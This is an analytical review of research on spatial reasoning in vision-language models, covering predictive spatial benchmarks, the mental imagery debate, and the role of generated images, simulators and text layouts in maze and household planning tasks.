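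### Why rotating everything can be easier than moving one thing

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 45.3% on local changes and 69.4% on rotations of the whole scene. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 43.2% and 66.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that an overall grasp of the layout is enough for the rotations.

The geometry suggests a simpler reason. Let v be the arrow from the pillow to the lamp. If the bed moves by t and takes the pillow with it, the new arrow is

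v′ = v − t

so the answer depends on how far away the lamp was. A lamp 3 metres east and 3 metres north of the pillow is also to the northeast, but after the bed has moved 2 metres north, it is 3 metres east and only 1 metre north. The answer is then "east" instead of "southeast".

If the whole scene rotates, both objects turn around the camera position c. With the lamp at a and the pillow at b, the new arrow is

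v′ = [c + R(a − c)] − [c + R(b − c)] = R(a − b) = Rv

where R is the rotation. The camera's position cancels out, and the length of the arrow doesn't affect its direction. A model that knows the lamp is to the northeast can therefore count two places clockwise round the eight compass points, for both the near lamp and the far one. It needs no distances and no picture of the rotated room.

If models answered by relabelling directions in this way, they shouldn't do better after the rotation than before it, at least when the questions are otherwise equally hard. We can check this using the detailed scores for Qwen3.7-Plus, which give its percentage accuracy on questions about direction.

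| Direction relative to | Original scene | One object moved | One object orbited around another | Whole scene rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera | 50.8 | 49.8 | – | 61.2 |
| An object in the room | 44.2 | 34.4 | 27.7 | 86.7 |
| The compass | 68.1 | 55.3 | – | 51.9 |

The compass scores are consistent with relabelling, since accuracy falls from 68.1% to 51.9% after the rotation. The scores for directions relative to the camera fit less well. The scores for directions relative to an object don't fit at all, because a model that gets the original direction right 44.2% of the time can't reach 86.7% just by shifting its answers.

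The object row also accounts for most of Qwen3.7-Plus's advantage on whole-scene rotation. For camera and compass directions alone, the model averaged 52.6% after a local move and 56.6% after a rotation. That is a gap of 4 points, compared with 23 points between its overall scores for the two levels.

One possible explanation is that these questions contain a shortcut. They ask the model to imagine being one object and facing a second, and to say where a third is. If the third object usually lies in the same direction, for example straight ahead, the answer after a 90-degree clockwise rotation is usually "right". A model could then answer from the angle in the prompt without using the photographs. Li and colleagues balanced how often each option letter was correct, but that doesn't make every direction equally common.

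Two other models provide circumstantial evidence for this. Spatial-MLLM-v1.1, which was close to chance overall, scored 56.2% on the original object-centred questions and 2.3% after the rotation. A model that keeps giving the same direction would produce this pattern if that direction is often right before the rotation and almost never right after it. Conversely, a version of Qwen3-VL-4B trained with reinforcement learning scored 7.6% on the original questions and 63.7% after the rotation. Running the questions without photographs would show how much of this comes from the text.

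The shortcut can't explain all of the strong results, because Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored 68.0% on compass directions after a rotation. Relabelling could account for that score if the model can read the original directions well, and it would be a legitimate way to predict this change. But it is a narrow form of transformation prediction, because it wouldn't help the model work out where the lamp is after only the bed has moved.

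### Specialised models and written reasoning

Six of the 21 models had extra training on spatial tasks. They scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, about the same as random guessing and below every other model. Two of them, SenseNova-SI-1.2 and Cambrian-S-7B, scored 16.1% and 17.1% on whole-scene rotation, where random guessing scored 27.4%.

The contrast was greatest on questions about which objects would move along with another. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 80.4% on these, SenseNova-SI-1.2 scored 13.4% and Spatial-MLLM-v1.1 scored 0%. Li and colleagues suggest that spatial training data contain too few cases of this kind. The format may also lower scores, because these are the only questions that can have several correct options, and an answer counts only if it lists exactly the right ones. Random guessing scored 11.3%, so a model that gets all 97 questions wrong is probably making the same mistake every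 time, such as always choosing one option.

The specialised models may have learned something about space despite these low scores, but whatever they learned didn't transfer to these questions. This is consistent with the *ReVSI* result that Cambrian-S-7B had mostly learned what rooms tend to contain.

Written reasoning had mixed effects. The main results come from prompts that asked for brief reasoning before the answer, which the researchers compared with prompts that asked for only the answer. Reasoning helped Qwen3.7-Plus with whole-scene rotations but made it worse at static and local questions. Qwen3-VL-4B showed the opposite pattern. A model can apply a rotation's angle in words, so it makes sense that a strong model would benefit there. The comparison doesn't show what longer reasoning would achieve.

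### Supplying the layout or a picture of the result

Li and colleagues also gave six of the models extra information about the original room, either a view from above or 3D data in text. The text gives each object's position, size and orientation, according to *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大？*, an article in the Chinese trade publication 雷峰网.

The view from above helped the general-purpose models somewhat, and the text helped much more. The text raised the closed models' accuracy by 30.7 points on average and the general open models' accuracy by 10.9 points. It lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for the spatially specialised models, which may have had little training on layouts in this form.

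The closed models in this test were apparently GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen3.7-Plus, which average about 51% on the whole benchmark. A gain of 30.7 points would bring them to about 82%, not far below the score of people who had only the photographs. If so, most of these models' errors come from failing to recover the layout, and they can usually answer correctly once they have it. The two general open models would reach only about 48%, so they must also have trouble using the layout.

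The other kind of help was a picture of the room after the change. For each question about a local change, an image generator received a photograph, a description of the change and a mask showing where the object should end up. The researchers calculated the mask from the true 3D geometry, so the generator didn't have to work out the new position. They tried two image generators, Qwen-Image-Edit and GPT-image-2, and a video generator, Seedance2-mini.

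The generated pictures and videos helped less, and less consistently, than the written layout, partly because some pictures were faulty. In a manual check of 600 questions, 80.3% of the models' wrong answers with Qwen-Image-Edit involved a faulty picture, such as one with a missing or deformed object. With GPT-image-2, the figure was 38.3%, so most of the wrong answers involved pictures without such faults.

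The models may still be able to use a picture of the result. The generated image shows where the moved object ends up, but the question may be about its relation to something in another photograph. The model then still has to connect the two views, which it was already bad at. The written layout removes this step by putting every object in a single coordinate system. A fairer comparison would use a real or rendered picture that shows both objects after the change.

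### What the supplied layout leaves untested

The results with a supplied layout are good evidence that perception is the larger problem for the closed models. They are weaker evidence that these models predict well, because the layout turns the question about the bed into arithmetic, as the mug's coordinates did. The arrow from the pillow to the lamp starts as (1, 1), and moving the bed by (0, 2) changes it to (1, −1).

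This also helps explain why text raised scores in SpaceCast-Bench, where the models received it along with the photographs, but not in RotOutBench, where it replaced the pictures. A list of coordinates contains the geometry the model needs, but a typed "b" doesn't describe the letter's shape. The closed models are also much stronger than the ones in RotOutBench, so part of the difference may come from their greater skill at calculation.

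Partial help with the geometry seems to help less. In a Princeton test called SSoN, models see four indoor photographs and have to find the one that shows a different space from the others. *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准* (杨, 2026) reports that people scored 83.3% and the best model 39.7%. Supplying the true camera parameters clearly helped, but the models still got fewer than half the questions right. These parameters describe how each picture was taken, so the models still have to work out where the objects are.

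Fine-tuning also provides direct evidence that local changes are hard for reasons other than perception. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,249 questions from the same generator, using rooms that don't appear in the benchmark. The model's overall score rose from 34.0% to 65.7%. It reached 76.7% on static questions and 70.8% on whole-scene rotations, but only 54.0% on local changes. On questions about compass directions, it scored 61.2% for the original scene and 42.4% after one object had moved.

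Some of this improvement probably comes from learning patterns specific to the benchmark. The model's score on static object-centred questions rose from 6.0% to 88.8%, a gain that would be easy to achieve if the correct answer were usually the same direction. On six other benchmarks, its average rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%, and its score on MindCube fell slightly.

Li and colleagues report one average gain from the written layout for each group of models, so it isn't clear whether the layout helped as much with predictions as with static questions. Separate figures for the two kinds of question would show how much trouble models still have with local changes when they are given the layout. Keeping only the scenes a model has read correctly, as Gao and colleagues did, would test prediction from photographs alone.

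## Imagining in pictures or in words

A VLM given a room's coordinates can predict where a lamp will end up by adding and subtracting numbers, without producing anything like a picture of the changed room. Whether this counts as simulating the room depends partly on whether simulation has to involve something like a picture. Psychologists debated the same question about people long before VLMs existed.

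### The mental imagery dispute

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether each pair showed the same object or mirror images. When the objects were the same, response time grew almost linearly with the angle between them, by roughly one second for every 60 degrees. People seemed to turn one figure in their heads at a steady speed until it matched the other. Rotations in depth took about as long as rotations in the plane of the page, which suggests that people were turning a solid object rather than a flat picture.

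Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images are like pictures because they preserve the spatial arrangement of what they represent. In one of his experiments, people memorised a map of a fictional island and then scanned their image of it from one landmark to another. They took longer when the landmarks were further apart. This is easy to explain if the image is like a picture, but there is no obvious reason for distance to matter if people remember the map as a list of facts.

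Zenon Pylyshyn argued that mental images consist of descriptions in a language-like code. In his view, the response times reflect what people know about the world. They know that a real object turns through every angle between its starting and final positions, so when asked to imagine turning it, they reproduce the time this would take. He found that distance no longer affected response times when people only had to give the compass direction from one landmark to another and were not told to scan between them.

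A machine could have either kind of image. The encyclopedia entry *Imagery, Mental* explains that Kosslyn defined scanning and zooming as functions that a digital computer could perform, and that a computer could also implement Pylyshyn's descriptions. But Shepard and Metzler's test doesn't carry over to VLMs, because a transformer does about the same amount of computation per token whatever the angle of rotation. A one-word answer therefore takes about as long for 20 degrees as for 160.

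### When a written simulation counts

A spatial world model can be in any format, as long as a system can read it, change it and use it for prediction. A VLM does all three if it writes down the coordinates of a mug's handle, applies the rule for a quarter turn and concludes that the mug will now fit in the box.

The best argument against counting text as imagining is that it contains only what the model wrote down. An accurate picture of the turned mug from table height would show that the handle is now hidden, even if nobody had asked. A model with only the coordinates would have to identify this as something to check and then work it out. However, a picture has to fill in every part of the scene it shows, so a model that draws the far side of the mug must invent any pattern on it, whereas a description can leave the pattern out.

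Written coordinates with a general rule should therefore count as a spatial world model of the properties they record. A memorised phrase such as "right becomes away" shouldn't, because it doesn't help with a turn of 30 degrees. So the VLMs of 2025 could still have had a spatial world model even if, as Lian and colleagues concluded, they reasoned mostly in language. However, that world model would consist of the VLM and the text it writes, so its success is weak evidence about what the hidden states could do alone.

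A model's written reasoning may also depend on a more visual internal representation. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which generate both text and images. Removing a single direction from their hidden states selectively disrupted text-only tasks that call for spatial imagery. If written reasoning does depend on a more visual representation, we can't infer the format of a model's internal representation from the format of its written reasoning.

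### The visual superiority hypothesis

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, ask when generating pictures helps a model reason. In their formal account, the world has a hidden state, and photographs and sentences are two kinds of observation of that state. A world model can reconstruct a scene by producing an unseen view from the views it has, or simulate the scene by producing the next observation after an action.

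Reasoning is then a series of pairs followed by an answer:

(r₁, o₁), (r₂, o₂), …, (r_H, o_H)

Each r is a step of reasoning in words, such as "now undo the last fold", and each o is an observation of the scene after that step. The model can write o as text, such as coordinates or a grid of symbols, or generate it as an image. It can also leave o out and keep track of the scene only in its hidden states.

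Wu and colleagues prove that the error in the answer is at most the sum of the errors in the reasoning steps and the errors in the observations. Leaving out the observations removes their errors but usually makes the reasoning harder. They also prove that observations can't reduce uncertainty about the next step by more than the information they carry about the scene, or by more than the information the next step needs. If the next step depends only on the mug's width, also showing its glaze in the picture adds nothing useful and creates more chances for error.

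From this, Wu and colleagues derive the *visual superiority hypothesis*: for tasks grounded in the physical world, generated images are more informative than verbal descriptions and draw on richer knowledge. The claim about richer knowledge rests on training data, since the internet has many videos of people folding paper but few careful descriptions of where each corner goes. They also prove a bound on error after fine-tuning that grows with the difference between the original training data and the new task. But only experiments can show whether this difference is smaller for pictures than for words.

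The information argument also can't fully explain when pictures help. A corollary states that later observations add no information if the first picture reveals the whole scene and every action has one certain result. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why pictures don't help with simple mazes. But pictures did help with another of their tasks, predicting which hole a ball will enter after bouncing off walls. The corollary applies to that task too, because the first picture shows the ball, its direction, the walls and the holes, and the reflections are perfect. The written steps of a long division also add no information to the original problem, but people find them useful. The benefit of pictures in the ball task must come from making the calculation easier for a limited model, or from the model's training.

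### Where generated images helped

To test the hypothesis, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the open model BAGEL separately on seven tasks. For each task, they prepared examples of reasoning with and without generated images. The table gives percentage accuracy for four of the tasks. Their project page lists the scores with images, and the first three text-only scores come from an automated summary of the same title by AI Paper Delta.

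| | Before fine-tuning | Text-only reasoning | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding, layout written as grids | 11.2 | 27.4 | 39.2 |
| Cube stacks, layout written as grids | 26.8 | 60.2 | 76.8 |
| Rearranging objects, no written layout | 31.6 | 40.0 | 66.6 |
| Real rooms, no written layout | 27.2 | 34.8 | 38.4 |

In the paper-folding task, someone folds a sheet up to four times and punches holes in it, and the model has to say how many holes of a given shape the unfolded sheet will have. In the cube task, the model sees a stack of cubes from three sides and counts how many cubes of one colour could be visible from another side. Each task had 480 test questions, so the gains of about 12 and 17 points are well outside the margin of error, but the gain for real rooms isn't. That gain also came entirely from the two kinds of question about where an object or region was relative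 to the camera, on which scores rose by 14 and 17 points. Scores fell slightly on the other four kinds.

Drawing images did not notably improve performance in mazes or Sokoban. BAGEL solved 70.6% of the mazes with images, and slightly more when it neither drew the maze nor wrote coordinates. Wu and colleagues suggest that one or two positions are easy to track without writing or drawing them. They masked the coordinates in the model's reasoning and trained small neural networks to recover them from the hidden states. These probes did no better than chance on a randomly initialised BAGEL, better on the pre-trained model, and almost perfectly after fine-tuning. The model had therefore encoded its position without stating it in words or pictures, but the researchers did not edit the hidden states to test whether it used this information.

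Two further checks make the main result more convincing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is built on the same language model as BAGEL, did about as well as BAGEL when trained on the text-only examples, so BAGEL's ability to draw hadn't obviously weakened its verbal reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved both verbal and visual reasoning but didn't close the gap between them. For paper folding, reasoning with images matched the accuracy of reasoning in text with less than a quarter of the training examples.

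However, only the paper-folding and cube-stack tasks compare pictures with a written layout. For the ball and the rearranged objects, Wu and colleagues left out the version with coordinates because they considered it too hard for models to locate objects precisely and do the arithmetic without tools. The results for these two tasks show that drawing the scene is better than not stating it, but not that pictures are better than words.

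Even in paper folding, the problem may be the length of the text rather than what text can express. Unfolding a sheet only requires reflecting positions. If the fold runs between columns 4 and 5, a hole in row 2, column 3 produces another in row 2, column 6. But the hardest puzzles use an 8-by-8 grid and four folds, and the model writes two grids for each of five states, or 640 entries. A list of the holes would be much shorter. If the model got each entry right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would write all 640 correctly in only 53% of puzzles.

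The cube stacks show the quality of the simulation more directly. The views that BAGEL drew had the right shape more than half of the time, while the accuracy of its written views fell to nearly zero for large stacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a program checked the text for an exact match and Gemini 3 Pro judged the images. Also, about half of the questions asked for the view opposite one the model had been given. The outlines of opposite views are mirror images, so a model that could only mirror pictures would have got about half of the shapes right.

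Other researchers have found much less benefit. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026), generated images lowered accuracy in most of the settings tested, and in SpaceCast-Bench they helped less than a written layout. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) reports that even inserting a correct image, as if the model had drawn it, didn't help on 500 spatial questions. The model had not learned to use intermediate images. Wu and colleagues trained for this, which may be why they got better results.

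### Looking from imagined viewpoints

Most VLMs can't generate images, but they can use a separate model that can. In *Test-Time Scaling with World Models for Spatial Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce MindJourney, which combines a VLM with a video generator that shows how a scene would look as the camera moves. Neither model needs further training to work with the other.

MindJourney starts from one photograph and a question. The camera can move forward, turn left or turn right, and can repeat each action up to three times, so the generator draws up to nine new views. The VLM scores each view on how much it helps answer the question and on whether it is worth exploring further. MindJourney saves the most helpful views and continues from the most promising ones, for up to three rounds. The VLM then answers from the original photograph and the saved views.

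On SAT-Real, a set of 150 questions about real photographs, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 67.3% to 82.6%. OpenAI's o1, which already reasoned at length in words, rose from 74.6% to 84.7% with one generator and to 77.3% with another. The smaller gains are within the margin of error for 150 questions, but every model improved by 4 to 11 points on a set of 500 synthetic questions.

The gains depended on the kind of question. GPT-4o's score on questions about moving objects fell from 85.0% to 69.6% with one generator and to 60.9% with the other. The generators move only the camera, and a new viewpoint can make it harder to tell what has moved. Longer imagined walks were also less reliable. Accuracy on the real photographs peaked after two rounds and fell slightly after three, when the generated views had become less faithful. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) likewise found that generating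 views for every question wastes computation and can mislead the model. It recommends generating them only when necessary.

### Passing features instead of pixels

A video generator computes an internal representation of a view before turning it into pixels, and the VLM's image encoder then has to turn the pixels back into vectors. *WorldMind* (Wang, Fu et al., 2026) skips both conversions. The VLM chooses a camera movement, the generator computes the new view, and a small trained network converts the generator's hidden features into tokens the VLM can process. The VLM can repeat this several times before it answers.

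These features are closer to pictures in Kosslyn's sense than to sentences, because each vector corresponds to a place in the view, though they are strictly neither. Some are more useful than others, so the researchers took features from four layers at four stages of generation and kept the best eight of the 16 combinations.

They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 40,000 examples to read the features and on 10,000 to choose movements, and then used reinforcement learning. The reward for each step was

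action validity × state validity × change in the chance of a correct answer

If a step raises that chance from 40% to 60%, but the new view scores only 0.5 for accuracy, the reward is 0.1 instead of 0.2. The model therefore gains less from a convincing but wrong view.

The full system raised accuracy from 57.4% to 71.1% on VSI-Bench, from 29.4% to 43.4% on MMSI-Bench and from 40.9% to 59.2% on a small version of MindCube. Wang and colleagues give an average gain of 16.0% over the base model, slightly more than the 15.3 points these scores imply. A smaller experiment shows better where the improvement came from:

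| | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench | MindCube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.4 | 29.4 | 40.9 |
| More reasoning in words | 55.9 | 29.7 | 40.7 |
| Simulator, pictures | 63.4 | 33.6 | 48.4 |
| Simulator, hidden features | 65.2 | 36.2 | 48.5 |

Pictures added 5.9 points on average, and replacing them with hidden features added another 1.5. So having a simulator mattered much more than the format of its output. Some of the 5.9 points may also come from training on spatial questions, which the base model did not receive.

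### Training the predictions into the VLM

*World2VLM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator only during training. The researchers take a photograph of a room, choose a camera movement and use the simulator to generate the resulting view. They then write forward questions about each pair of views, such as where a television will appear after the camera turns right, and inverse questions, such as which movement brought the television to the centre. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 of these questions and refined it with reinforcement learning on 1,000 more.

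They tried two generators, Stable Virtual Camera and HY-WorldPlay, and compared the results with those of a version of MindJourney built on the same VLM. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Base model | Simulator while answering | Trained with Stable Virtual Camera | Trained with HY-WorldPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-Real | 44.7 | 31.3 | 72.7 | 69.3 |
| SAT-Synthesized | 39.6 | 51.8 | 59.2 | 65.2 |
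| VSI-Bench | 33.0 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 39.1 |
| MindCube | 29.3 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.9 |
| Average | 36.6 | 38.7 | 52.1 | 52.6 |

The simulator lowered this small model's score on SAT-Real by 13 points but raised GPT-4.1's by 15. A VLM has to choose useful views and interpret them correctly, so a weak one may gain little from a good simulator.

Before reinforcement learning, training on both kinds of question raised the average to 46.8%, compared with 43.4% for forward questions alone and 41.5% for inverse questions alone. On SAT-Synthesized, training on forward questions raised the score by 10.8 points, while training on inverse questions lowered it by one point. Learning to recognise a movement evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can predict its result.

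World2VLM's large gains are on SAT, whose questions about camera movement resemble the training questions. On MindCube, its best score is only a few points above the 32.4% expected from random guessing on the full benchmark. The model has therefore learned to predict some results of camera movements, but it shows little sign of being able to build a layout from several views. The main comparisons do not include a model trained on the same number of ordinary spatial questions, so they do not show how much the simulated movements contributed.

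### A missing ability or a cheaper route

A VLM that does better with a simulator may have been unable to predict the new view itself, or may have been able to do so only slowly and unreliably. A calculator can similarly raise a student's exam score even if the student knows how to multiply. The simulator also adds knowledge. If the photograph shows half a sofa, the simulator fills in the other half from what it has learned about sofas, so the VLM may have lacked this knowledge rather than the ability to change its viewpoint.

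World2VLM's fine-tuning may have taught the VLM something new or made an existing ability easier to use, and the method's success doesn't show which. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) suggests that training on intermediate images may strengthen a model's internal spatial representations, but higher scores alone can't confirm this.

A better experiment would compare several kinds of help on the same scenes. Suppose a photograph shows a mug with its handle pointing right, and the question is which way it points for someone on the opposite side of the table. The answer is left. Researchers would keep only the scenes that the model reads correctly from both sides when it sees real photographs. They would then show it the first photograph and ask for the answer in four conditions:

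- immediately
- after written reasoning, with increasingly generous length limits
- with a correct picture from the other side
- with an irrelevant picture, to check whether any extra image changes the score

Before giving any help, they would also probe the hidden states for "left" and edit them to see whether the answer changes.

If the model can imagine the view but needs a lot of computation to do so, longer reasoning should eventually bring its accuracy close to what it achieves with the correct picture. Alternatively, its hidden states may already contain a usable "left" that doesn't reach its answer. If it can't imagine the view, longer reasoning should make little difference, its hidden states should still encode "right", and only the correct picture should help. If even the correct picture doesn't help, as in *ThinkMorph-SSL*, the model can't combine the picture with the question,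 and the experiment provides little evidence about whether it can imagine the view.

Existing results suggest that small open models lack the ability to imagine spatial changes. More reasoning in words didn't help Qwen3-VL-8B in the WorldMind experiment, and the hidden states of the models in SpatialProbe barely changed after a described rotation. The evidence is less clear for stronger models. Gemini 3 Flash solved 99.3% of Wu and colleagues' Sokoban puzzles without generating images, while BAGEL generated images and solved 39.3%, so simulation in words can work very well when the state is easy to write down.

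World2VLM would be a good place to start because the same VLM is available before and after training. Researchers could describe a camera movement to both versions and test whether their hidden states change to represent the new view. If only the trained version's states do, and editing those states changes its answers, then training has taught the model to predict the new view and use that prediction to answer. If its answers improve without this change in its hidden states, it has more likely learned verbal rules about camera movements.

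## Planning over many steps in mazes and household tasks

A planner has to link many predictions into sequences and choose among those sequences. Researchers often test this with mazes, because a program can check every route. The strongest models of late 2026 solve most ordinary mazes, even from pictures. But a model can solve a maze by searching through text, so a correct route may reveal little about how well the model represents space.

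### One maze, three methods

Suppose a maze has nine cells, each labelled by column and row, counting from 0 at the top left. The start is (0,0) and the exit is (2,2). One way to describe the maze is to list the pairs of cells that connect:

(0,0)–(1,0), (1,0)–(2,0), (0,0)–(0,1), (0,1)–(0,2), (0,2)–(1,2), (1,2)–(1,1), (1,1)–(2,1), (2,1)–(2,2)

Another is a grid of characters, where S is the start, E is the exit and # is a wall:

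```
S . . . .
. # # # #
. # . . .
. # . # .
. . . # E
```

The grid uses 25 characters for nine cells because it also shows the walls and openings between them.

A model that follows a familiar pattern might try to reach the exit by going right twice and then down twice. That would work in an empty room, but here a wall below (2,0) blocks the path.

A text search instead writes down which cells are one move from the start, then two moves, and so on:

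| Moves | New cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0), (0,1) |
| 2 | (2,0), (0,2) |
| 3 | (1,2) |
| 4 | (1,1) |
| 5 | (2,1) |
| 6 | (2,2) |

This method is called breadth-first search. Working backwards from the exit gives the route: down, down, right, up, right, down. With the list, the search only has to match labels. It would work just as well if the cells were called "apple" and "pear", although the list would then give no information about where they are. Searching the grid takes a little more work, because the character below S comes five places later in the text, and the model has to infer that the two cells are neighbours.

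Planning by simulation means predicting the result of each move from one's own representation of the scene and choosing a move based on those predictions. It can overlap with search, which also requires information about where each move leads. The list supplies this information, so the model only has to keep track of it. With a picture, the model has to find the walls and work out the moves itself, even if it then writes everything down.

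### The same mazes as a list and as a grid

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four models 50 mazes of each size from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9 cells. They call the grid version of the mazes "visual", but it consists of typed characters, and the other version contains no images either. The study therefore tests how models reason about a layout in text and doesn't measure their visual perception.

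When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86%, 78% and 80% of mazes at the three smallest sizes using the list, and 34%, 28% and 16% using the grid. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 5-by-5 mazes.

| | List, basic prompt | List, step by step | Grid, basic prompt | Grid, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 86 | 34 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 30 | 32 | 32 |
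| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 78 | 0 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 74 | 16 | 30 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to one format rather than on a robust spatial world model. This is plausible, but something in the grid version may have limited all four models. With step-by-step reasoning, their grid scores were all between 26% and 34%, even though their list scores ranged from 30% to 86%. In the paper's example grid, walls seal off the exit. If some of the test grids had the same fault, no model could have solved them.

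The scoring may also be too strict. The mazes can contain loops, so a maze can have several shortest routes, but an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference route exactly.

It is unclear how much written reasoning helps. In a third condition, the models gave the route first and explained it afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored 74% from the list and DeepSeek-Chat scored 80%, even though an explanation can't help a model find a route it has already given. The models may have reasoned first anyway, or the basic prompt may have caused some other problem, such as answers in the wrong format.

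Li and colleagues also fine-tuned T5, a small language model. After training on 5-by-5 mazes, it solved 81% of new mazes of that size but only 9% of 9-by-9 mazes. A drop this steep suggests that the model had learned something closer to a pattern than a general search method, although longer routes also give more chances for error.

### Do models reuse what they have worked out?

In a follow-up, the models answered four true-or-false questions about distances along the paths of one maze, with the last question repeating the first. Li and colleagues report that models largely treat each question as new, but their results differ by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually repeated its whole search. Claude Haiku 4.5 often referred back to its earlier analysis, and it was exactly as accurate on the repeated question as on the first at every maze size.

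Repeating a search doesn't show that a model lacks a map, since a person might also check a route twice. Changing the answer is stronger evidence, because a model that consulted one stable map would give the same answer each time. DeepSeek-Chat was right on 50% of 5-by-5 mazes when first asked and 84% when asked again, so it must have changed its answer in at least a third of them.

The example prompt for this test is also faulty. Its printed connections form two separate groups of cells, and the repeated question asks which of two cells is closer to a third that neither can reach. A connection may have gone missing in printing, but if the real prompts had such gaps, some questions had no answer.

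Another follow-up used questions about distances between the corners and the centre to test whether the first two answers would help the models with the third. Accuracy on the third question was within 3 points of the average for the first two. However, neither of the distances in the third question appears in the first two or follows from them, so the models had little to reuse.

### Maze pictures turned into text

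*VSP* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) separated perception from planning in mazes and block puzzles, and found that models did better on every task when given text instead of a picture.

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, examined how newer models solve mazes from pictures without tools. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5.5 gave a shortest route or correctly said there was none for 96 of 100 mazes. With no reasoning, it got 15 right, fewer than the 28 it would have got by calling every maze impossible.

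In its visible reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 copied out a maze row by row, tried a route, hit a wall and tried another. But it had misread the 8-by-8 maze as 10 by 10, so it was searching the wrong maze. When Rodríguez Salgado supplied the correct grid as text, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 31 to 90. Even when told to trace the path by eye and not build a grid, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began listing the walls row by row.

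The evidence about GPT-5.5's method is less direct. The model did worse on 20-by-20 mazes, solving four of ten, and three of those four had no route to find. Rodríguez Salgado attributes this to a search that needs more tokens than the model's budget allows. But the model ran out of tokens on only two of the six mazes it failed, and it finished the other four with wrong answers. Harder mazes would also take more reasoning if the model imagined the moves one at a time.

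Models released since then read mazes well enough that a text version helps little or not at all. Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the Sokoban tests with GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave both models the same mazes as pictures and as text. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 97.8% from pictures and 98.7% from text when it had to give the whole route at once. GPT-6.1 solved 89.3% from pictures and 82.2% from text. Random moves solved 7.4%.

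Success at planning can depend heavily on how well a model reads the picture. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 13.8% of the mazes from pictures and 48.9% from text. After Zhang and colleagues trained it to read Sokoban boards, leaving its language model unchanged, it solved 67.1% of the mazes from pictures without training on mazes. The language model could evidently already plan many of these routes when given the positions of the walls.

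### When the rules are unknown

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) describes 50 mazes in which models have to discover some of the rules. Keys open doors of the same colour, and switches open gates elsewhere in the maze. The prompt lists the possible actions but doesn't explain what the objects do.

GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of these mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7. All their successes came from the 15 mazes without a switch. To open a gate, the agent has to stand on the switch and use the "toggle" action. GPT-6 Astra never did this, but it tried to pick up a switch 63 times. Claude Opus 5.5 solved four mazes that need at least 77 actions, so long routes weren't the obstacle.

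Claude Opus 5.5 also tried to pick up a key from a neighboring cell 570 times, but only 7 times while standing on it, as these mazes require. In MiniGrid, a widely used set of simulated grid worlds, agents pick things up from a neighboring cell. The model seems to have kept applying a familiar rule after the pictures showed that it didn't work. A planner can search perfectly and still fail if it mispredicts the effect of a single action.

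The conditions were hard, though, because the models saw only the current picture and the three before it, plus a summary of past events. In preliminary runs with other models, removing a written description of the current state cut the number of solved mazes from 27 of 45 to 5. Explaining the mechanisms in the prompt did not help in those runs, so ignorance of the rules may not be the only problem. The study also has no human scores.

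### Ordering pictures and actions in a household

*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow longer sequences of household actions. Its 8,972 questions come from 29 activities in a robot simulator, seen through the robot's camera. For example, the robot might open a fridge, put a tomato inside and close the door. In the forward task, the model sees the first picture and the actions in order, and has to put the remaining pictures in order. In the inverse task, it sees the pictures in order and has to put the actions in order.

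The table gives the percentage of steps at which the pictures and the action matched, for sequences of three, six and ten pictures.

| | Forward, 3 | Forward, 6 | Forward, 10 | Inverse, 3 | Inverse, 6 | Inverse, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 64.2 | 46.9 | 86.3 | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1 | 60.8 | 37.0 | 87.9 | 70.0 | 56.6 |
| Humans | 93.6 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 96.3 |

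People scored between 92% and 98% at every length, while both models got much worse as the sequences grew. Part of the drop occurs because guessing works half the time with three pictures but rarely with ten. Still, the human scores show that the long sequences contain enough information to be solved.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the inverse task is easier because models are better at reasoning about the past in words than at simulating the future visually. The scoring also favours the inverse task. Swapping two neighbouring actions in the middle of a sequence makes two steps wrong, but swapping two neighbouring pictures makes three wrong, because each picture belongs to the step before it and the step after it. Random guessing on ten pictures would get about 11% of steps right in the inverse task but only about 2.5% in the forward task. The scoring can't explain the whole difference,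 because GPT-5 also did better on the inverse task when only a perfect order counted.

Neither task requires a model to imagine an unseen result. In the forward task, the model sees all the later pictures, so it can look for the one with an open fridge and no tomato inside. It also doesn't choose any actions. ENACT is therefore better evidence about keeping track of a changing scene than about planning.

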